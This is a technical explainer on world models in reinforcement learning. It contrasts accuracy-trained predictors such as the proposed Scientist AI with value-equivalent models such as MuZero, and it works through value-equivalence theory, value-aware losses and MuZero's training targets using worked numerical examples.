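# World models trained apart from the objective they serve, compared with value-equivalent models such as MuZero

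## Models, predictors and the selectors that use them

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. A robot with a world model of a kitchen can predict, before it moves its arm, that a cup pushed past the edge of the counter will fall. To decide what to do, the robot also needs a selector, the part of the system that uses a model's predictions to choose actions or experiments. Every selector has an objective, the quantity its choices are meant to maximize, such as points in a game. One kind of selector is a planner, which compares sequences of actions before the system takes any of them.

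Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the core idea as predicting how an environment changes over time and how that change depends on an agent's actions. Control engineers have long planned with such models. A well-known modern version is a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. *K-PWM* (2026) describes it as combining compressed images and a recurrent predictive model with a controller that chose the actions.

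Some teams train a world model only to predict accurately and leave the objective to the selector. Others train it to predict what the selector needs to choose well, as DeepMind did with its game-playing program MuZero. The choice matters for AI safety because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which depends on a predictor that has no goals. Its designers rely on the training method to keep goals out of the predictor.

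### State, action, reward, policy and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. For example, a commuter might decide every morning whether to carry an umbrella. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the weather and where the umbrella is. The observation is the part of the state that the commuter can see, which is a grey or clear sky through the window. The available actions are to carry the umbrella or to leave it.

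The reward is a number assigned to each step. In this example, it is −1 for carrying the umbrella, which keeps the commuter dry; −10 for getting soaked; and 0 for staying dry without the umbrella.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Suppose half of all mornings are grey, and rain follows 60% of grey mornings and 5% of clear ones. The policy of always carrying an umbrella scores −1 a day. Never carrying one averages −6 on grey mornings and −0.5 on clear ones, or −3.25 a day overall. Carrying one only on grey mornings averages −0.75 a day, which is better than either of the others.

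Value is the expected sum of future rewards from a state when the agent follows a given policy, so it covers more than the immediate reward. If the same commuter is at the office on an evening that is certain to stay dry, taking the umbrella home gives a reward of −1 and leaving it there gives 0, so leaving it has the higher immediate reward. But the expected reward the next morning is −0.75 with an umbrella in the house and −3.25 without one. The expected total through the end of that morning's walk is therefore −1.75 for taking the umbrella home and −3.25 for leaving it.

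Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a starting state $s_0$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0\right]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways events might unfold, each weighted by its probability. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point next year counts for less than a point now.

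### How a selector uses a model

The rain percentages are a small world model. Under this model, given a grey sky and the action "leave it", the probability of a soaking is 0.6. The general notation is $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and the action.

A selector runs the model on both actions, scores the predicted outcomes with the reward function, and takes the action with the larger total. Under a grey sky, that means comparing −1 with −6. For a longer plan, the selector feeds each predicted state back into the model with another candidate action and adds up the rewards along the imagined path. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 sequences, so practical planners look at only some of them. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores branches that have looked good so far. Some selectors do their planning before the moment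 of decision. Murphy calls this background planning, in which a program trains a policy on imagined paths in advance.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the world model as descriptive and the planner as normative. Separating the two allows the same model to be reused for different goals. A gardener who waters the beds only when no rain is coming could use the commuter's forecasts unchanged, with different rewards. The separation also makes failures easier to trace, because a commuter who gets soaked may have had a wrong forecast or may have assigned the wrong reward to getting wet.

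But a selector picks the option with the highest predicted score, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. If a model predicts with certainty, from only two dry walks, that a certain side street never gets rain, the commuter will go that way every day without an umbrella. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call these mistakes "false treasures", because they exist in the model and not in reality. They blame overconfidence and propose a model that keeps several explanations of the data.

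### Training for accuracy

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training means finding parameters that make a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are on the training data. Gradient descent computes how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times.

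An accuracy-trained predictor's loss measures only how well its probabilities match observations. The standard example is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.9 for rain has a loss of 0.105 if it rains. If it stays dry, the loss is 2.303, because the forecast gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1.

Now suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain is $p = 0.6$ and considers reporting some other number $q$. By the forecaster's own lights the expected loss is

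$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

When the true probability is 0.6, reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.984, reporting 0.5 gives 0.693, and reporting 0.6 gives 0.673, the lowest possible. The slope of $L$ is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which equals zero only at $q = p$, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is the minimum.

For a neural network in training, $p$ corresponds to the frequency of rain among the training examples that the network represents similarly, rather than to a private belief. Gradient descent pushes the network's output towards that frequency.

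The gap between the expected loss of a report and the lowest possible loss is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the report of 0.9, it is 0.311. Murphy defines the loss of a world model as this divergence averaged over situations and actions, but the formula does not specify where the situations come from.

Log loss doesn't account for how bad it is to get wet, but a small change would add this. If a developer counts errors on rainy days double, the best report for the same morning rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the forecasts lean towards rain for a reason unrelated to the weather. Bengio and colleagues use this contrast in the 2025 proposal to mark where goals begin. They say a classifier trained with plain log likelihood has no goal, while one that artificially gives a class twice the weight has a preference.

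Murphy describes a large system with this kind of separation, DreamerV4, which plays the video game Minecraft. Its developers first trained a world model on 2,500 hours of video of people playing, along with the players' keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. They then added reward functions and trained a policy inside the model's simulated games.

### Training for planning

Predicting everything accurately takes a lot of computation, and a planner may use very few of those predictions. DeepMind (2020) gave the example that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops. This suggests training the model with a loss based on the predictions the planner uses.

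The best-known result is MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They objected to the classical practice of learning a model first and planning with it later, because the agent then cannot adjust its model for planning. MuZero turns a game screen or board into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it for each move it considers. From the hidden state it predicts the reward, the value and the move that its own search would favour. The training loss covers only these predictions, plus a standard penalty on large parameters. The hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen or match the true state of the game. This makes MuZero a value-equivalent model, which must be right about value but may be wrong about the rest. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero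 at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

A model of this type for the commuter would predict points, and training would build the commuter's objective into it through the loss. It might never distinguish drizzle from a downpour if both lost the commuter 10 points, and the gardener, who cares how much water falls, could do little with it.

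### Scientist AI and the choice of experiments

Scientist AI, by contrast, is trained only for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 out of fear that capable agents trained to pursue goals could escape human control. One part of the system generates theories to explain the data, and a second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues call only the first part a "world model", but in the wider sense the two parts together form one. LawZero, a research organisation, has since continued the work. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls the system's core the Predictor. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for example, the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a rule called consequence-invariance,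 under which no training signal may depend on the downstream effects of deploying the model's predictions. They argue that a Predictor trained this way can forecast what agents will do without being an agent.

The 2025 proposal also covers how scientists decide what to measure next. In its research cycle, the system holds several theories at once, a trained experiment generator proposes experiments, humans run or simulate them, and the results join the dataset for the next round. The generator is a GFlowNet, a type of model that samples objects with probability proportional to a reward. The reward here is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which both predict the same outcome has zero gain, while one for which they predict opposite outcomes with certainty has a gain of one bit, because the result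 shows which theory is right.

This generator is a selector whose objective is information gain. The loss that trains the predictor to be accurate does not include information gain, but the generator influences which observations the predictor trains on next.

LawZero later described a narrower design. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that performs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages across them. In the 2026 safety paper, the dataset is likewise fixed for each training run, but the observed consequences of a deployed prediction can enter a larger dataset for a later run. Someone or something must still decide what that larger dataset contains, so the narrower design only postpones the issue.

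### The question

Does a trained model depend on the selector's objective even when that objective is absent from the model's loss? The objective is absent if no term of the loss contains the reward, the value, the information gain or whatever else the selector is meant to maximize. The model depends on the objective if training with a different one, in the same environment and by the same method, would have produced a different model.

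An objective may still influence a model trained apart from it, by affecting which data the model is trained on. Suppose two commuters each train a model on records of their own walks to predict how wet a walker gets. Both use the same log loss, which doesn't include how much either minds getting wet. The first hates rain and always carries an umbrella under a grey sky. The second doesn't mind rain and never owns an umbrella. The first therefore has no records of walking without an umbrella under a grey sky, while the second has dozens, so the two models may disagree about that case.

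The answer may also differ for the model and for the whole system. Even if training would produce the same predictor whatever the selector's objective, the predictor and selector together would still pursue an objective. The 2025 proposal concedes that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach some goal, acting on the answers and feeding back the observations. Bengio and colleagues repeat in 2026 that their guarantees concern the Predictor and do not prevent its use inside an agentic system. Conversely, a model can depend on an objective without having that objective itself. The careful commuter's model depends on the commuter's dislike of rain because that dislike left a gap in the model's data, but the gap does not give the model a preference for staying dry.

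## What a value-equivalent model must get right and may get wrong

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines which errors a value-equivalent model may make. The definition depends on the policies a planner might consider and the values it might assign to states, so a model can meet it for one objective but not another.

### The Bellman operator

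A program can work out the value of a policy by starting with a guess and improving it. The guess is a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman operator turns the guess into a new one by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big)$$

In state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ according to the policy $\pi$, collects a reward and moves to state $s'$. The new guess for $s$ is the reward plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the old guess for $s'$, and the two sums average this over the possible actions and their outcomes. The commuter at the office did one such update without a discount, adding −1 for carrying the umbrella home to the −0.75 expected the next morning to get −1.75.

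As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, repeating the update converges to the policy's true value from any starting guess. Suppose a machine gives one point at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Starting from a guess of 0, the updates produce 1, 1.9, 2.71 and approach 10, the discounted sum of all future points.

The operator depends on the environment's rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $p$. An agent with a learned model has only approximations of them, $\tilde{r}$ and $\tilde{p}$, which give a slightly different operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. If the two operators give the same result for every policy and function that comes up during planning, the planner reaches the same answers as it would using the real environment.

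### The definition, and a bus that never goes to the market

Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions that assign numbers to states. A model is value equivalent to the environment for $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can include a planner's rough intermediate value estimates, which need not be the true values of any policy.

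Suppose a passenger can take a bus, which is action $a$. The bus goes to the harbour ($s_1$) half the time and the depot ($s_2$) the other half, but never to the market ($s_3$). The passenger values the harbour at 10, the depot at 0 and the market at 5. The ride gives no reward and there is no discount, so the Bellman update for the bus is the average value of where it goes, $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$.

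Now suppose the model is too crude to represent a coin flip. It must put a probability of 0.98 on one destination and 0.01 on each of the other two, which leaves three possible models. The harbour and depot models each have an expected log loss of $-0.5\ln 0.98 - 0.5\ln 0.01 = 2.31$. The market model has a loss of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$, because it gives both real destinations a probability of 0.01. Training for accuracy would therefore produce the harbour or depot model.

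The harbour model gives the bus a value of $0.98 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 5 = 9.85$, and the depot model gives it 0.15. The market model gives it $0.01 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 0 + 0.98 \times 5 = 5.0$, which is correct. The market model is therefore the only one of the three that is value equivalent for this passenger, even though it is wrong about nearly every trip.

If the passenger could take a tram worth 6 instead, the tram would be the better choice. A planner with the market model compares 5 with 6 and takes the tram. With the harbour model, the planner compares 9.85 with 6 and boards the bus, which is really worth 5. (The depot model also leads to the tram, but only because its error happens to point the other way.)

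A second passenger sells vegetables and values the three places at 0, 0 and 10. The bus is worth 0 to this passenger, but the market model values it at 9.8 and the harbour model at 0.1. If the passenger could instead sell a few carrots on the corner for a value of 1, a planner using the market model would board the bus and get 0, while one using the harbour model would correctly stay on the corner.

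| Model of the bus | Log loss | Value to the first passenger | Value to the second passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on the harbour | 2.31 | 9.85 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 on the depot | 2.31 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 on the market | 4.61 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| The truth, half harbour and half depot | 0.69 | 5 | 0 |

The first passenger's problem with the harbour model is an instance of Proposition 3 from Grimm and colleagues. They prove that the maximum-likelihood model, which gives the observed data the highest probability (or equivalently, has the lowest log loss), may not be value-equivalent even when value-equivalent models exist.

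But the problem arises only when the model is too crude. A model that could represent a fair coin would have a log loss of 0.69, lower than any of the three, and be right for both passengers. With enough capacity and data, training for accuracy leads to the true model, which is value equivalent for every set of policies and functions.

When the model is only nearly accurate, the guarantee can be weak. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard bound. If the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment is at most $\epsilon$, then its error about the value of the policy that collected the data is at most

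$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.0001, the bound is 140. But no policy can earn more than 100 in that setting, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and a typical model may do much better. Still, a low log loss doesn't by itself ensure good values.

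Often no model in the available class is exactly value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues give an example where coming close is enough. An agent earns a point each time it arrives at a home state. From home, one action returns it there 60% of the time and the other 40%, so the first is better. Every model in the class must give home and one of the two other states equal probability. The maximum-likelihood model estimates the chances of returning home as 30% and 40%, which makes the worse action look better. The model with the smallest value error estimates them as 50% and 40%, so the planner chooses correctly, even though this model gives the remaining state zero probability after the first action when the true probability is 40%. Grimm and colleagues' experiments with small models also favoured value equivalence.

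### How the class shrinks

Enlarging the set of functions can leave fewer value-equivalent models, as the bus example shows. Suppose a larger model can use any probabilities. If it puts probability $t$ on the market and splits the rest evenly between the harbour and the depot, it gives the bus a value of $10(1-t)/2 + 5t = 5$ for the first passenger, whatever $t$ is. So infinitely many models are value equivalent for this passenger, from the true model at $t=0$ to "always the market" at $t=1$. For the second passenger, the same model gives the bus a value of $10t$, which is correct only at $t=0$. A model that is value equivalent for both passengers must therefore be the true model of the bus.

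Grimm and colleagues prove this pattern in general. Adding policies or functions can shrink the class of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. If the true model is among the available models, it always stays in the class, and it is the only one left once all policies and all functions are included. If the true model is not available, including all of them leaves the class empty.

Showing that a model matches the environment exactly doesn't require checking every function. A model that has the rewards right and averages two functions correctly will also average any weighted sum of them correctly. A third passenger whose values are the sum of the first two passengers' values would therefore add no new requirement. In a finite environment, it is enough to check as many linearly independent functions as there are states, under one policy for each action that always takes that action.

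The size of the class has a formula too. Take the rewards as known, and let the environment have $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. Suppose there are $k$ functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, and $m$ policies, none of which the others can reproduce by mixing their action probabilities state by state. Then the dimension of the class, roughly the number of quantities in the model that can still vary freely, is at most

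$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right).$$

For example, Four Rooms is a small grid world with 68 squares and four moves. With no requirements, a model of it has $67 \times 68 \times 4 = 18{,}224$ free probabilities. With four policies and ten functions, the bound is 15,776, and each further function lowers it by 272. With 68 functions it is zero, so only the true model remains. With a single policy, 68 functions still leave a bound of 13,872, because one policy isn't enough to separate the effects of all four moves. The bound is slightly loose because its proof doesn't use the fact that probabilities add up to 1, which is also why the bus example needed two passengers, not three.

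Grimm and colleagues turn the definition into a training loss by adding up the differences between the two operators:

$$\ell_{\Pi,\mathcal{V}} = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left\lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \right\rVert$$

Apart from reward prediction, the objective affects this loss only through the choice of $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains as many independent functions as there are states and $\Pi$ covers every action, only the true model has zero loss, whatever the objective. The loss becomes specific to one objective when the developer limits $\mathcal{V}$ to the functions useful for that objective. This limit also allows the model to be smaller, because a small model can't be right about everything.

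### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition allows any functions, so it can require a model to predict more than a planner needs. Suppose the commuter can see a neighbour's car through the window, and its colour has no effect on rain, umbrellas or points. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains the function that assigns 1 to states with a red car and 0 to the rest, the model must predict the car's colour correctly.

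Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove this requirement. They apply the Bellman operator $k$ times in a row and ask the model to match only the final result. As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less, and in the limit all that remains is the policy's own value. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

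where $\tilde{v}_\pi$ is the value of the policy in the model and $v_\pi$ is its value in the environment. The developer now has to choose only the policies. Since no policy's value depends on the car, the model can have the car change colour at random.

Unlike the earlier class, this one generally contains many models even when $\Pi$ includes every possible policy. The 2021 paper proves that an optimal policy for any of these models is also optimal in the real environment, and that this holds even if $\Pi$ contains only the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy.

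A value-equivalent model can include moves that are impossible in the real environment. When Grimm and colleagues trained one for Four Rooms and plotted paths through it, the paths contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. These errors balanced out, so the policies still had the right values.

The paper also connects this idea to MuZero. It works with a simplified version of MuZero's loss:

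$$\ell^\mu(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\left(V_{t+k} - v(z_t^k)\right)^2 + \left(r_{t+k} - \tilde{r}(z_t^k)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z_t^k$ is the model's hidden state after $k$ imagined moves, and $v$ and $\tilde{r}$ are the value and reward that MuZero predicts from it. The observed reward is $r_{t+k}$. The target $V_{t+k}$ is the discounted sum of the next $n$ observed rewards plus an estimate of the value after them. The result is that, for some positive constant $C$,

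$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell^\mu(S_t)\right] \;\geq\; \left\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that generated the data. The right-hand side starts from the policy's true values, applies the model's operator $K$ times and measures how far the values move. In a proper value-equivalent model they don't move at all. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the squared proper value-equivalence loss, up to a constant, and pushing it to zero would make the model proper value equivalent for $\pi$.

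The proof rests on three inequalities. The average of a squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, so the proof can replace the sampled rewards and values with their averages. Next, the distance on the right is at most the sum of the error in MuZero's value estimate, the mismatch between model and environment after $K$ steps, and the errors in predicted reward. The loss contains the last two directly. It also controls the error in the value estimate, because an estimate $v$ that is far from the truth must change a lot when the real operator acts on it:

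$$\lVert v - v_\pi \rVert \leq \frac{\lVert \mathcal{T}_\pi^n v - v \rVert}{1-\gamma^n}$$

The derivation assumes that the largest value errors don't occur in states the policy rarely visits. It treats the value estimate from MuZero's search as equal to the network's own estimate, and it uses squared errors where MuZero uses a different loss. More importantly, the bound covers one policy, whereas guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues added a loss for past policies to MuZero and got a small improvement on Atari games. Finding out whether real MuZero models are value equivalent requires measuring them, because the bound applies to a simplified loss.

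### Value-aware losses when outcomes are random

Researchers trained models on value errors before the term "value equivalence" existed. In 2017, Amir-massoud Farahmand, André Barreto and Daniel Nikovski introduced value-aware model learning, whose loss penalized the model for its worst error across a family of possible value functions. Farahmand's 2018 iterative version used the agent's current value estimate instead of the family. A model with zero loss under this version is value equivalent for that estimate.

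In practice, the agent sees only one of the outcomes that could follow an action, so the loss has to be computed from samples instead of the average value. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call a practical loss calibrated if every model that minimizes it also minimizes the loss the developer wanted. They proved that the usual sampled losses, including MuZero's, are uncalibrated when the model itself is probabilistic.

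The bus makes the problem easy to see. Suppose it now goes to the harbour 60% of the time and to the depot otherwise, so it is worth 6 to the first passenger. The model has one parameter $q$, its probability for the harbour. The sampled loss draws one destination from the model, compares its value with that of one real destination, and squares the difference. The two destinations either match, for a loss of 0, or differ by 10 points, for a loss of 100. The expected loss is

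$$100\left[0.4q + 0.6(1-q)\right] = 60 - 20q$$

The sampled loss is lowest at $q=1$, so training produces a model in which the bus always goes to the harbour and is worth 10. The intended loss, $(10q-6)^2$, would have led to $q=0.6$ and the correct value of 6. The results differ because the sampled loss also includes the variance of the model's predicted values, $100q(1-q)$, which falls to zero when the model is certain.

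The correction is to draw several outcomes from the model, estimate that variance and subtract it. Voelcker and colleagues tried this on randomly generated problems with few states, where the corrected loss gave the smallest value errors except when outcomes were nearly deterministic. On simulated robots, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped with a humanoid and made less difference with a dog. MuZero's loss also trains the value function together with the model. If the model is stochastic, this can produce wrong values even when the model is perfect, and subtracting the variance doesn't fully fix the problem. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the values with a separate loss.

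The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random environment. In the original fair-coin bus example, the deterministic model "always the market" gives the first passenger the correct expected value of 5. But the market can replace the coin flip only under that passenger's values.

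### One objective and many

Value equivalence therefore permits errors that are harmless for one objective but serious for another. Adding an objective rules out more errors, unless the existing requirements already cover it. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using recorded data, makes this dependence on the objective explicit by treating two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if that goal's value function scores them the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the phrase "task-relevant misspecification" for a model that is right about value but wrong about the observations.

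Proper value equivalence for all policies still covers only one reward function. In a maze with a single exit and a discount factor of 0.9, a square $d$ steps from the exit has an optimal value of $0.9^d$. Suppose the model predicts that a move leads to the wrong square, but the predicted and actual squares are both three steps from the exit. Both squares are worth 0.729, so the model still gives the move the correct value of $0.9 \times 0.729$, or about 0.656. If someone moves the exit next to one of the two squares, the same error can send the agent the wrong way.

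Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, worked out how many objectives it takes to rule out such errors. They start from an agent's Q-values, the total reward it expects from each action in each state, and ask whether only one set of transition probabilities fits them. They construct environments, with any number of states from four up, where a single reward function is never enough, even with exact values for every policy and every discount factor. But if each state has its own goal, with a reward for arriving there, the exact values of almost any policy determine the transition probabilities.

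If the environment is finite and deterministic, almost any single reward function is enough. The maze is an exception because its reward is so simple that many squares have the same value. A small random bonus on every square would give them different values, but the agent's value estimates would then have to be accurate enough to tell the squares apart, which is hard if the bonuses are tiny.

A value-equivalent model is allowed to be wrong about its environment, but it isn't always. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, giving one agent four goals about position and the other four goals about speed. Neither agent had an explicit model, so they searched for the transition model that best fitted each agent's Q-values. By squared error, the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. MountainCar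 is deterministic, which makes a model easier to recover. In Four Rooms, one goal was enough to recover a nearly perfect model when moves were deterministic, four were enough when wind could push the agent off course, and twenty were enough when the agent could be teleported at random.

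## How MuZero trains its model and what the trained model contains

Grimm and colleagues analysed a loss that leaves out part of MuZero's training. The full algorithm also trains the model on the choices of its own search, and those choices change as the model improves. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers ran experiments on games and small simulated machines to learn what such a model contains.

### Three networks and a search

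Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three neural networks. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, $s^0$. In an Atari game, its input is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and computes a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. In symbols,

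$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

where $k$ counts imagined moves. To examine a line of play in chess, MuZero applies $h$ once to the current board, then $g$ once for each move in the line and $f$ to each hidden state along the way.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero's search uses them only to rule out illegal moves in the current position and relies on its networks for the rest. Deeper in the search, it can consider an illegal move or continue after checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict illegal moves, because they never occur in its training games.

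The search builds a tree of imagined positions, adding one position per simulation. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps choosing the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value the search has found so far after taking the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the action. $P$, the policy prior, is the probability that the prediction function's policy gives the action. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the networks compute the new hidden state, reward, value and policy, and the search updates the averages on the path back to the start.

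The policy prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. Suppose the search has tried "left" 15 times, with an average value of 0.6, and "right" once, with a value of 0.7. If the prior is 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right, left scores 0.897 and right scores 0.825, so the search tries left again even though right has the higher average value so far. With a prior of 0.5 for each, left would score 0.756 and right 1.95, so the search would try right.

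After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real action at random, favouring the actions that the search visited most.

### Where the training targets come from

MuZero stores its games and trains on samples from them. For each sample, it computes the hidden state of one recorded position and applies the dynamics function to the next $K=5$ recorded moves. It then compares its predictions with targets at every step:

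$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in the brackets are the losses for reward, value and policy. The reward loss starts at $k=1$, after the first move. The last term penalizes large parameters.

The reward target $u$ is the reward the game gave. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss for board games, which give no reward until the end.

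The value target $z$ for Atari games adds up the next $n=10$ rewards and completes the sum with $\nu$, the search's own estimate of the value ten steps later:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Completing a target with an estimate is called bootstrapping. Suppose the agent scores one point on the fourth step and none on the other nine, and the search estimates the value of the position after the tenth step as 6. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, the target is $0.991 + 0.970 \times 6 = 6.81$, and about 85% of it comes from the search's estimate. In Go, chess and shogi, the value target is the final result, so the search affects it only by choosing the moves.

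The policy target $\pi$ is the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. If 40 of 50 simulations went to left and 10 to right, the target is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The policy loss is lowest when the network predicts exactly these shares. It has the same form as the log loss used to score forecasts, but it compares predictions with the planner's choices instead of events in the world.

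Every training target therefore depends on the objective. If a developer scored the same recorded games by a different rule and reran the search, the rewards, values and visit shares could all change. No term in the loss compares a prediction with the next screen or board.

MuZero's policy network guides its search and is then trained to match the share of visits the search gave each move. The improved network guides the next search. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old games again with the latest networks. It uses the new visit shares as policy targets in 80% of its updates, so those targets keep changing even though the recorded moves stay the same.

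The objective also affects how often MuZero trains on each Atari position. MuZero samples positions more often when the search's value differs more from the observed return. To correct for this, Schrittwieser and colleagues weighted each sample in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A position sampled four times as often counts a quarter as much each time, so the average loss is the same as with uniform sampling.

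### Playing without the search

With only one simulation, MuZero takes its action from the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested trained agents this way on the 57 Atari games, and the agents still played well. More simulations improved the average score slightly, up to about 100. In Go, playing strength continued to rise with searches of up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. Over this range, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect model.

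Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of search on eight tasks in five domains:

- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero
- Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with changing mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- Go on a 9×9 board
- three tasks in simulated physics: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand

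Researchers trained versions of MuZero that used deep search only to compute policy targets, only to choose actions during training, or to do both. None of these versions searched at evaluation. The researchers scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero, which also searches at evaluation, gets 100.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Search for both |
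|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

An agent that used search throughout training but not at evaluation kept a median of 90.3% of full MuZero's score. Search at evaluation made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go. A version that looked only one step ahead during training and didn't search at evaluation kept a median of 46.7%. Most of the benefit of search on these tasks therefore came during training.

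Search helped MuZero's training by supplying targets and by choosing the agent's actions, which determined the situations it experienced. In Sokoban, using search to choose actions did not help without the targets from deep search. In Hero and Minipacman, the version that used search only to choose training actions scored highest.

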